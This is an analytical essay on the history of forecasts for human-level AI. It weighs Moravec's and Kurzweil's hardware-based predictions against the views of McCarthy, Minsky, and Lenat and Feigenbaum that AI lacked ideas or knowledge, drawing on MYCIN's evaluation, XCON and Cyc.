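Kurzweil's memory of these numbers is unreliable. According to Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a set of extracts from the 2024 book, he argued for 10¹⁴ in a 1993 debate with Marvin Minsky, his former teacher. His November 1992 column had given a number 200 times as large. He told Science Friday that about a trillion calculations a second would be enough, a hundredth of the figure in his book. Wink writes in his notes on the book that, in the debate with Minsky, Kurzweil thought computation was the important ingredient, while Minsky thought algorithms could do the job.

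Kurzweil's forecast did not change when the estimate fell. Since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges exchanging written messages with it will be unable to tell it from a person. If the date depended only on hardware, a hundredfold cut in the estimate should have brought it forward by almost nine years, assuming a doubling time of sixteen months. According to Fourmilab's review of the book, in 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a brain around 2020 and machines to pass the test around 2030. The 2005 forecast therefore allowed about ten years for software, without a calculation to support that figure.

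Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the most careful survey of such estimates. He compared several methods, including counting signals between neurons, scaling up from the retina and working from the brain's energy use. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The estimates he took most seriously ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Moravec's number and all of Kurzweil's published ones fall inside that range, but it is so wide that, with a doubling every sixteen months, computers need almost eighteen years to cross it.

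### Where the software would come from

Kurzweil thought that intelligent machines would need more than fast hardware. "The hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient," he wrote in 2005, in a passage quoted by AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and he called the software of intelligence "even more critical". He had made the same point in 1992, arguing that a large neural network (a program made of simple connected units loosely modelled on neurons) would still need the right organisation and would then have to learn, which takes people a couple of decades.

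Kurzweil claimed that computing power sets the pace because software keeps up with it. He based this mainly on brain science. In 2005 he wrote that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that researchers quickly turned new data into working models. He argued that engineers could learn the general pattern of wiring in each brain region, without copying every nerve fibre, and build artificial networks on the same plan. The company Synaptics had already done this with a chip modelled on the retina. He later cited the 43-million-fold speedup in optimisation as evidence of progress in software generally.

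AI Impacts pointed out that although Kurzweil argued that understanding grows exponentially, he never expressed its growth in years or compared it with the growth of hardware. Doubling the number of scans need not double understanding, and even steady exponential growth may start too far from the goal to reach it by 2029.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also funded a large brain research institute, attacked the same step in a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out his argument. Allen was disputing Kurzweil's forecast that a "singularity", a change so fast that people without enhanced minds could not follow it, would come by 2045. Allen saw only three ways to get the software. Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail or duplicate one from scans, or programmers could create something equivalent from scratch.

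Allen expected none of these approaches to succeed by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly, through unforeseen discoveries such as the brain's ability to reorganise itself, and that each level researchers understand reveals a more complicated one below. He called this the complexity brake. Duplicating a brain runs into the same difficulty, because a scan shows how the parts connect, but a working copy also requires knowing how each part behaves. He also saw no exponential improvement in AI research that would help build intelligence from scratch.

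Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen thought, since the genome has to contain it. The genome's three billion letters take up about 800 million bytes, but they are so repetitive that they compress to about 50 million, and he assigned roughly half of those to the brain. The trillions of connections in an adult brain come from a much shorter plan that reuses the same circuits many times. He answered the point about irregular discoveries by saying that single events can be unpredictable while their combined result is smooth, as with the molecules of a gas.

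The genome argument limits how much there is to discover, but not how long the discovery will take. A combination lock's code is only a few digits long, but a thief may still need all night to find it. Allen's case is no better supported because, as AI Impacts pointed out, he gave no measure of how fast brain science or AI was moving.

AI then advanced in a way neither man had argued it would. The successes Kurzweil cites in his 2024 book, such as the language models GPT-4 and Gemini, came from training large networks of simple units on enormous collections of text, not from brain scans. This is closest to Allen's third way, creation from scratch. Allen may well have been right about the pace of brain science, but he expected too little from AI research, whose progress was plain within a few years of his article.

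### Kurzweil on the late arrival of neural networks

The learning methods that were meant to supply the software took a long time to develop. Kurzweil had seen some of the early work himself. In 1964, while still at school, he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell, who had built a neural network called the Perceptron that recognised printed letters. It still worked fairly well when Kurzweil covered part of a letter, but it failed when he changed the size or typeface. Rosenblatt told him that the machine had too few layers, and that repeatedly feeding the output of one layer into another would fix the problem. Rosenblatt had not yet tried this, and he died in 1971 before he could.

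By then Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons* (1969), in which they proved that a single-layer network cannot perform certain simple tasks, such as telling whether a drawing is all in one piece. Kurzweil writes that this conclusion ended most funding for neural networks. Networks with several layers became common about a decade after Rosenblatt's death, but those with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical. Kurzweil says the approach was largely ignored until the mid-2010s, when hardware "finally unlocked" its potential. He compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which needed lighter and stronger materials than were available.

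The history Kurzweil tells includes more causes than the comparison does. Rosenblatt had an idea that nobody tested for years, funders withdrew, and training data were scarce as well as computing power. Near the end of his life Minsky told Kurzweil that he regretted the book's influence. Whether he had much to regret depends on how far slow hardware was already holding the field back. The lost funding did the field little harm if no affordable computer could have trained a useful network before about 2010. But if the loss did set the field back by decades, slow hardware was not the only obstacle.

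Kurzweil also explains why programs built from hand-written rules failed, and his explanation doesn't depend on computer speed. A set of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so ten rules have 1,023, and any combination may produce an error that no single rule would. He argues that beyond a certain size, each rule added to correct one mistake is likely to cause more than one new mistake. He calls this the complexity ceiling. Since AI researchers spent much of the slow period writing such rules, Kurzweil himself attributes a good part of the delay to a poor choice of method.

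Kurzweil does think slow machines held back the General Problem Solver. If a proof takes twenty steps and the program can choose among ten axioms at each one, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs. A PDP-1, at his figure of 100,000 operations a second, would need more than 30 million years to try them all, even at one operation per proof. He says a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959, so a machine of the same price would finish the search in about ten minutes. But a proof of thirty steps would take ten billion times longer, or roughly 200,000 years. Because of the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described, sixty years of hardware progress extended the program's search by only about twelve steps.

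### When computers reached the brain's power

Moravec's first forecast failed badly. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy about a million MIPS within ten years. In 1998 he wrote that the best experimental supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. A million MIPS therefore still cost several million dollars twelve years after his deadline.

The later forecasts for supercomputers did well. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010. The Japanese K computer reached that speed, ten petaflops (10¹⁶ FLOP per second), in November 2011, and Elhefnawy (2022) compares it with Kurzweil's estimate. Reilly, another blogger who followed the forecast, gives 1.026 petaflops for IBM's Roadrunner, which set its record in 2008. That was ten times Moravec's estimate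 for the brain, if one FLOP counts as one instruction. Elhefnawy says popular articles often put the brain at a thousand petaflops, which the American supercomputer Frontier has also passed, with 1,194.

Whether affordable machines have matched the brain's computing power depends on whose estimate of the brain one uses. Kurzweil has given two recent figures for what a dollar buys: 135 billion calculations a second on Science Friday, and half a trillion in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. He describes both as a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, which fits only the second. At these rates, $1,000 buys between 1.35 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s, and by these figures they did. Kurzweil predicted 10¹⁶ for $1,000 around 2020, which is 20 to 74 times higher than these figures.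 At a doubling every sixteen months, machines would reach that level between about 2030 and 2032.

| Forecast | Power, in operations per second | Date forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² for $1 million | 1986 | Still several times too expensive in 1998 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10¹⁶ in a personal machine | 2012 | Not reached by 2024 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a cheap machine | 2020s | Reached by about 2024 |
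| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2010 | Reached in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | 20 to 74 times short in 2024 |

The prices make the forecasts look somewhat better than they should. polymath07 points out that the last two machines on Kurzweil's chart are Google's specialised processors for neural networks, which customers can rent but not buy, so their hardware prices are reconstructions. They are also much worse at other work than a general-purpose computer of the same nominal speed.

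In 1992 Kurzweil forecast that a desktop computer would match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2012. He started from the Ricoh RN100, a neural computer 150 million times slower than that estimate. His mistake was to assume that both the number of components and the speed of each would double every eighteen months, so that power would quadruple. If power only doubles every eighteen months, the same starting point leads to 2033. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer in the world, Titan, reached 17.59 petaflops, slightly less than he had forecast for a desktop computer.

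A computer's power also depends on more than its speed in arithmetic, as Moravec had learned from the Connection Machine. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages internally. On this measure, the brain was still at least about as powerful as Sequoia, the leading supercomputer of the time, and perhaps up to thirty times as powerful. By Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, however, Sequoia had already overtaken the brain, because it could do 16 petaflops.

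### What AI could do by then

When supercomputers passed these marks, AI was far from human level. In 2011, the year of the K computer, IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, but Wink recalls that its second and third guesses were often laughable. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI at MIT, thought machines were at least two decades away from describing images. The next month, Google presented a program that could.

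This counts against anyone who thought brain-sized hardware would be enough with the methods of the day. It counts less against Moravec, who had written in 1998 that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He said AI would have to wait until the power became affordable. The supercomputers of 2011 mostly simulated physics, and nobody ran a serious attempt at human-level AI on them.

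The affordable machines arrived alongside more capable AI. By 2024 language models wrote essays and passed bar exams, though *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024) lists three obstacles that Kurzweil still saw to general intelligence: the models lost track of earlier input, lacked common sense, and missed social signals such as tone of voice. The timing fits Moravec's forecast closely, but his calculation concerned the power to run a mind, and companies had trained those models on thousands of processors at once. The power of a single $1,000 machine in 2024 therefore explains little about why the models appeared when they did.

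### Is the brain a useful yardstick?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the entire method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a person. His main target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed to train such a machine. But he began with Moravec.

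Yudkowsky objected that a brain and an AI program use computation in different ways. The brain's total describes the design that evolution found. A program of another design may need far more or far less computation, and its needs fall as researchers learn more, so no particular date follows from the brain's total. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI to appear in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that people tend to forecast AI about thirty years ahead, whenever they make the forecast, and that Cotra's median of roughly 2050 fit this pattern.

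Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that such comparisons are useful for setting bounds on a date, not for pinpointing it. If a computation as large as the brain's, or even a generous estimate of evolution's, becomes affordable within the century, that is a reason to take AI within the century seriously. This defence is sound, but it gives up the precision that made Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts interesting. The parallel with watts is also a little unfair to them, because extra computation often improves a poor program and extra electricity does not. The brain at least proves that some design works with that much computation.

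The two sides also disagree about what Moravec predicted. According to Yudkowsky, he predicted human-level AI for about 2010. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that the necessary 10 trillion operations a second would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. If his forecast for AI is tied to the first date, he was plainly wrong about AI, although right about the supercomputer. His defenders tie it to the second date, which has not yet arrived. His 1998 remark about waiting for affordable computing power supports them, though he made it ten years after the book.

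### Forecasts in 2026

Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date. In a 2018 survey that Kurzweil cites, AI experts' combined prediction for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. The consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s or 2050s before it dropped to 2029 in May 2022. In July 2026 the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second milestone is much harder because the system must withstand two hours of adversarial questioning and also assemble a model car from instructions.

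The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions, reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. To count as AGI, a machine must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kurzweil's forecast sets a lower bar, a strict version of the Turing test whose rules he agreed in a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A machine could pass that test in 2029 and still fall short of the institute's definition.

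## The case that the right ideas were missing

Moravec and Kurzweil both tied the arrival of human-level AI to the price of computing. John McCarthy thought that programmers did not yet know what to tell the computer, and that a cheaper machine would not help them find out. He made this argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, written in May 1976, about two weeks after the date on Moravec's essay. He doubted that even a billion times the power would be enough with the ideas of the day, and he thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase.

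### Two days for one picture

McCarthy called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to argue the point. At a thousand operations for each picture and 160 seconds for each operation, a PDP-10 would process one picture of a million points in

1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds,

or a little under two days. On the KL-10, a newer model, McCarthy reckoned 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. He also wanted to deduct more than a factor of 16 for operations that a program could skip, and 16 alone would cut the two days to under three hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If he had a brute-force solution, he could have shown it working on a photograph.

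A slow computer delays an answer without changing it, so anyone with a working method could show that it worked by waiting for the result. But in 1976 nobody could list a thousand operations that would turn a photograph into a description of the scene.

But McCarthy's arithmetic leaves out the computing needed to find those operations. Success on one picture does not show that a method works in general. At 160,000 seconds per picture, a PDP-10 would take five years to test a method on 1,000 pictures, and a KL-10 would take one year. A researcher who then changed an early operation would have to start the test again. Memory was also short, since a PDP-10 program could address only 262,144 storage locations, about one for every four points in the picture.

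### McCarthy thirty years later

McCarthy still held his view at the end of the slow period. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would reach human level.

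McCarthy pointed out that some programs had abilities that children acquire only as teenagers, while no program had certain abilities of a two-year-old. He concluded that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities reflected what their designers understood well enough to program. But Moravec could explain the same uneven abilities by computing power, since he thought that a two-year-old's skills use far more of the brain than algebra does.

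McCarthy also proposed a general rule that if people do a task better than computers, or if computers need a great deal of computation to do it as well, then the designers do not understand the mechanisms the task requires. Under this rule, Deep Blue's victory at chess is as much a sign of missing ideas as a defeat would have been. Only success with little computation could count against him, and that would also confirm that old computers were fast enough. The rule is a reasonable definition of understanding, but it does not establish what held the field back.

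McCarthy did give a definite view on Go, which programs still played very badly. He thought this was because nobody had written a program that could do what human players do, which is to divide the board into smaller positions, analyse each one and then work out how they interact. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had new ideas, as McCarthy expected, but they had trained neural networks to judge positions, using a great deal of computing power, rather than programming in any such division of the board.

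### Minsky on the wrong problems

Marvin Minsky agreed that the machines were good enough. He wrote in *Future of AI Technology* (1992) that modern hardware could run almost any program people were able to create. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because programmers seldom write programs that their computers can't run.

He blamed the delay on how researchers chose their problems and methods. Everywhere he went, he found people arguing over whether to store knowledge as statements in logic, as the numbers in a neural network or as a semantic network, which joins concepts with labelled links. He wanted machines that used several of these at once and chose among them according to the problem. Statistics or neural networks may work well when many causes each have a small effect, while logic may be better when a few causes have large effects.

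Minsky was harsher by 2003, when he joined an online discussion, *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003), which a user called rick++ had started after *Wired* reported his criticisms. Minsky wrote that some researchers had tried to build "baby machines" that would learn everything from experience, but had given them inadequate ways of learning. You cannot teach algebra to a cat, he wrote. He argued that neural networks and programs that evolve by mutation had solved interesting problems but had not reached "high intellectual levels", because they could not examine what they had done and change their approach. He considered logic too precise for reasoning by analogy. He also complained that robot-building had spread through the universities like an epidemic, and that students were losing their time to loose connections and worn joints.

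His complaints about other researchers were not entirely consistent. He told Discover that they had concentrated on problems people call hard, such as chess, and had made little progress on easy ones, such as answering questions about a story for six-year-olds. He told Web of Stories that most researchers had got stuck trying to build robots that could do everyday things. Small children can do those things too, but he thought they were the wrong abilities to work on. He wanted researchers to study common sense, and his favourite example was that you can pull something with a string but not push it. He said in 1992 that no computer knew this, and he said the same in 2010 in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview in which he called the search for one magic method "a disease that has spread through my profession".

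Minsky gave NOVA another reason for the delay. The pioneers had hoped for a machine about as smart as a person within thirty or forty years, and he still thought it "could have happened". But around 1980, he said, the great laboratories disappeared, companies stopped funding projects that would take ten years to pay off, and university posts filled up. Almost all his earlier students had become professors, but almost none of the later ones did. MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that he told a symposium there had been much progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". If he was right, ideas were scarce partly because the people who might have had them could not find secure jobs. His account fits poorly with Moravec's recollection that funding rose in the early 1980s and was shared by many more groups.

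Minsky's list of dead ends has held up poorly. In slides for a 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Neural networks could do so reliably within about six years, and the language models of the 2020s can explain why nobody pushes things with string. Both advances came mostly from scaling up neural networks, an approach he had listed among the failures. He was right that the programs of 2003 lacked common sense, but he seems to have misjudged which line of research would produce it.

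### What a faster machine adds to a search

McCarthy's side could also draw a theoretical argument from the combinatorial explosion, one that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the field. If a program has b choices at every step, a machine S times faster extends its search by

log S ÷ log b steps.

With 35 choices at each step, a machine a million times faster can search only about 3.9 steps further in the same time (6 ÷ 1.54, the base-10 logarithms of a million and 35). A millionfold speedup takes about twenty doublings, so if speed doubles every eighteen months, each additional step takes nearly eight years.

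Suppose instead that somebody finds a way to discard all but six of the 35 choices at each step without losing the good ones. Searching six steps ahead used to mean examining 35⁶ sequences, or about 1.8 billion. With six choices per step, a computer can search almost twelve steps ahead by examining the same number. To reach twelve steps with the old program, it would have to be about 1.8 billion times faster. The idea also makes later hardware more useful, because a million-fold speedup now adds nearly eight steps.

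Such savings seem possible because real problems have structure. McCarthy discussed NP-complete problems, a large class for which every known general method can take time that grows exponentially with problem size. He wrote that people often solve particular cases much faster than the general methods guarantee, but cannot always do so. He admitted that nobody had identified exactly which properties make the quick solutions possible.

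The argument is sound for programs that search exhaustively, and it explains why such programs disappointed. It does not apply to tasks such as filtering a picture, and it does not show how much four extra steps are worth, which varies with the task. It proves only that brute force fails on large problems, not whether some other method could recognise a face or hold a conversation with little computation.

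### Human-level ability from little computing power

Today's version of McCarthy's position is mostly about learning. Companies train language models on thousands of processors, and some researchers believe that a better learning method could reach human-level ability with far less computing power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a new kind of AI to succeed language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he writes that, if efficiently implemented, it would need "very little compute" to get from a random starting state to AGI, and that it would not rely on training data for its capabilities. Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain as a yardstick is also compatible with a better method needing far less computing power.

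An amount of computing that counts as "very little" in 2026 could still be far too much for the computers McCarthy had in mind. A 1-MIPS machine running continuously for ten years executes about 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions. By Kurzweil's recent figures, $1,000 of 2024 hardware performs as many operations in under three seconds. A method that learned everything a person knows in one day on that hardware would be a major advance, but a PDP-10 would need more than 350,000 years to do the same work. Byrnes could therefore be right about the future even if McCarthy was wrong about the 1970s. However, McCarthy was thinking mainly of programs that people write, and the designers of such programs have done much of the learning beforehand.

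To confirm the modern claim, someone would have to build a system that acquires a person's range of abilities using a small, stated amount of computation. That amount would have to include any computation used to produce the training data. Small models now often learn from the output of large ones, so counting only their own training understates the computation they depend on. McCarthy's claim about the past is harder to confirm, because it requires a program with human-level ability that runs within the speed and memory of a 1970s machine. Failed attempts would not refute either claim, because an untried method might still work.

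### New programs on old machines

If ideas were the main shortage, modern programs should do well on old machines. Nobody can test this for human-level ability, since no program with that ability is small enough to load on them. A comparison over a shorter period gives some support. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six. If so, training the new program on 2019 hardware would have cost around $440, and OpenAI paid about a hundred times that because it lacked later methods and better data.

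A factor of one hundred is large, but hardware that doubles in speed every eighteen months improves by about that much in ten years. Such a saving does not bring a model of this kind anywhere near running on a PDP-10. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion internal values, more than 5,000 for every storage location that a PDP-10 program could address. It needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per value to produce each word or part of a word, which takes fifty minutes at a million operations a second. Even GPT-2 falls far short of human ability. McCarthy would have answered that the design is wasteful. He may have been right, but nobody has yet produced a design that avoids the waste.

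Hardware set a firmer limit on real-time vision. By Moravec's figures, the eye delivers ten million points a second, and a PDP-10 could execute only one instruction for every ten of them. Any program would therefore have had to ignore at least nine tenths of the points as they arrived, so McCarthy was right to say "perhaps".

There is no comparable limit for reasoning, and his claim that the computers of the 1970s were sufficient in principle may be true. But a program can be possible in principle without anybody having a realistic chance of writing it. In his 1976 essay, Moravec applied the mathematics of the combinatorial explosion to the designers themselves. The number of possibilities they must examine to find the best arrangement of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. With twenty parts and ten options for each, there are 10²⁰ designs. An engineer who builds the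 system in four stages of five parts tries only 4 × 100,000, or 400,000, besides some planning of how the stages fit together. The engineer will finish this design, though it will probably be bigger and less efficient than the best one.

This gives a reason for the order of events in Moravec's comparison with aviation. The first programs to do a task will usually be inefficient, so people can build them only when computers are fast enough to run them anyway. More efficient versions will follow, as Nanochat followed GPT-2. McCarthy's remark about the shortest path to AI is consistent with this, since a researcher might need a million times the computing power to discover a program that could have run without it.

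Byrnes leans towards thinking that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow, unless a change of paradigm gives them a different problem to work on. Within a paradigm, that would mean researchers find the ideas they need promptly and hardware determines the rate of progress, much as Moravec claimed. McCarthy's case still applies to changes of paradigm. This exception also raises a difficulty for Byrnes's forecast. He expects experiments with the future method to be quick because it needs so little computing power, but thousands of researchers have been able to run such experiments for years, and none of them has found the method.

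## The case that programs lacked knowledge

McCarthy thought that AI was waiting for fundamental ideas. Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat thought that the ideas were mostly good enough and that programs had too few facts. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum called their position the knowledge principle. It holds that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about that task, including facts, rules of thumb and good ways to describe the problem. They also hypothesized that intelligence does not require a sophisticated, undiscovered method of reasoning.

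### Forty-three million molecules

Their main evidence was Dendral, the chemistry program that Lighthill had also singled out. In one problem, the program had to work out how the atoms of a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N are joined. The table shows how many possible structures remained as Dendral's builders added each source of information.

| Information added | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
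| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

The last row, which adds nuclear magnetic resonance data, accounts for 79 per cent of the reduction on a logarithmic scale. Nuclear magnetic resonance is a second measurement of the sample that shows how its atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. Some of the reduction therefore came from new data about this compound rather than from general knowledge of chemistry, although a program could not have used the data without rules for interpreting them.

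A computer would have to become 43 million times faster to search 43 million structures as quickly as it searches one. That would take 38 years if speed doubled every eighteen months. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that in 1965 one could instead talk to the chemists who solved such problems routinely. They argued that knowledge, unlike a faster machine, can curb the combinatorial explosion itself. But they accepted that a large enough speed-up might be enough for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess or understanding spoken words in real time. Moravec had used both tasks as evidence for his view.

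Knowledge has diminishing returns too. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules bring a program to the level of an ordinary practitioner in many useful, narrow tasks. Doubling that number would bring it most of the way to an expert's level, and further rules would help only with rare cases.

### How MYCIN got its rules

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended drugs for serious infections. One of its rules says that if an organism is Gram-negative (it fails to hold a certain dye), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the program closes half of the remaining gap to certainty:

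0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

MYCIN reasoned backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it found every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered this method simple and partly improvised, which fit their argument that the program's ability came from the rules.

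Experts can rarely list everything they know, so the builders could not write all the rules in advance. They ran the program on cases, showed its mistakes to specialists, and changed or added rules. A companion program, Teiresias, helped the specialist find the faulty rule. The knowledge also drew on published cases and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals. All of it was tested, and it accumulated only as fast as experts could examine errors.

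### The blind test

After extending MYCIN to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, the team compared it with doctors. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports that a physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth set of prescriptions.

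Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
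|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist is too small to show that it was better, particularly with only ten cases. The doctors who had treated the patients matched it on the second measure, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected that treatment. The test does support the more modest conclusion that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as specialists did when somebody else had examined the patient and written up the findings.

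Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's specialist-level performance mainly to its detailed knowledge and its systematic use of that knowledge, since a program does not forget rare diseases. They did not measure the two separately, but the result does show that a machine of about 1 MIPS was enough for this level of performance on this task, since MYCIN ran on a PDP-10 that it shared with other users.

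### Six thousand rules

Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers as collections of parts. From 1981 it used XCON, a rule-based program that its author John McDermott first called R1, to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. The company had to extend the program to keep up with its business. XCON's reasoning was as simple as MYCIN's but ran in the other direction, from the facts of the order towards a finished configuration.

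XCON began with fewer than a thousand rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 in seven years and that about half of the rules changed every year, or about twelve every working day. The paper described the program's performance as still satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change, and Digital was developing a new language for writing the rules.

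This record only partly supports Kurzweil's claim that every rule added to a large system soon creates more than one new mistake. XCON still worked with thousands of rules, but maintaining it took increasing effort. Faster computers would have done little to reduce that effort, because the company kept changing its products and people had to decide how each change affected the rules.

### Where the knowledge ran out

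By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, which worked well within their subjects but failed absurdly just outside them. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and concludes that it has measles. People also get worse outside their subject, but they can fall back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that cars do not catch diseases.

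The builders of expert systems had left this general knowledge out to make the programs efficient. A program that schedules work for a milling machine may record only whether the machine is available. If somebody drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can see that large parts will still rest on it and small ones may fall through. The program cannot work this out because it has no description of the plate. Combining many expert systems does not solve the problem, because each one simplifies time, objects and people in its own way.

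Understanding language constantly requires general knowledge. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", the grammar does not show who was flying, so a reader has to know something about statues and air travel. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program that could handle unexpected situations would need both broad everyday knowledge and the ability to draw analogies with distant subjects. They called this the breadth hypothesis and admitted that the evidence for it was weaker than for the knowledge principle.

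Part of that evidence came from Lenat's own work. He had built two programs to make discoveries, AM in mathematics and its successor Eurisko in half a dozen fields. Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Lenat had expected computer time to limit it eventually, but he decided that the real limit was how little knowledge it had started with. This is one of the few cases in which a researcher of the period used a lot of computing power and reported that something else was the limit. It is still one man's judgement, since he could not rerun Eurisko with the missing knowledge added.

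### Cyc

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to supply the missing knowledge by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author assumed readers already knew. If an article said that people use up coke to turn ore into metal, the team would record that coke and ore must each be worth less than the metal. They would then generalise this to the rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than its inputs.

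Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that fewer than a million entries, or frames, would be enough to make a real difference. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, with 30 frames each, would need 900,000. Minsky's guess that people store four lasting memories an hour gives about 800,000 over the 200,000 hours that their paper allowed for growing up. Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted 200 person-years, $50 million and about a decade. At 2,000 working hours per person-year, each worker would have to produce 2.5 frames an hour to reach a million.

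The first stage was meant to prepare for the second, in which the program would know enough to understand ordinary text and would learn faster by reading than people could teach it. After perhaps another decade, it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Lenat did not think success was certain. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that few people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works".

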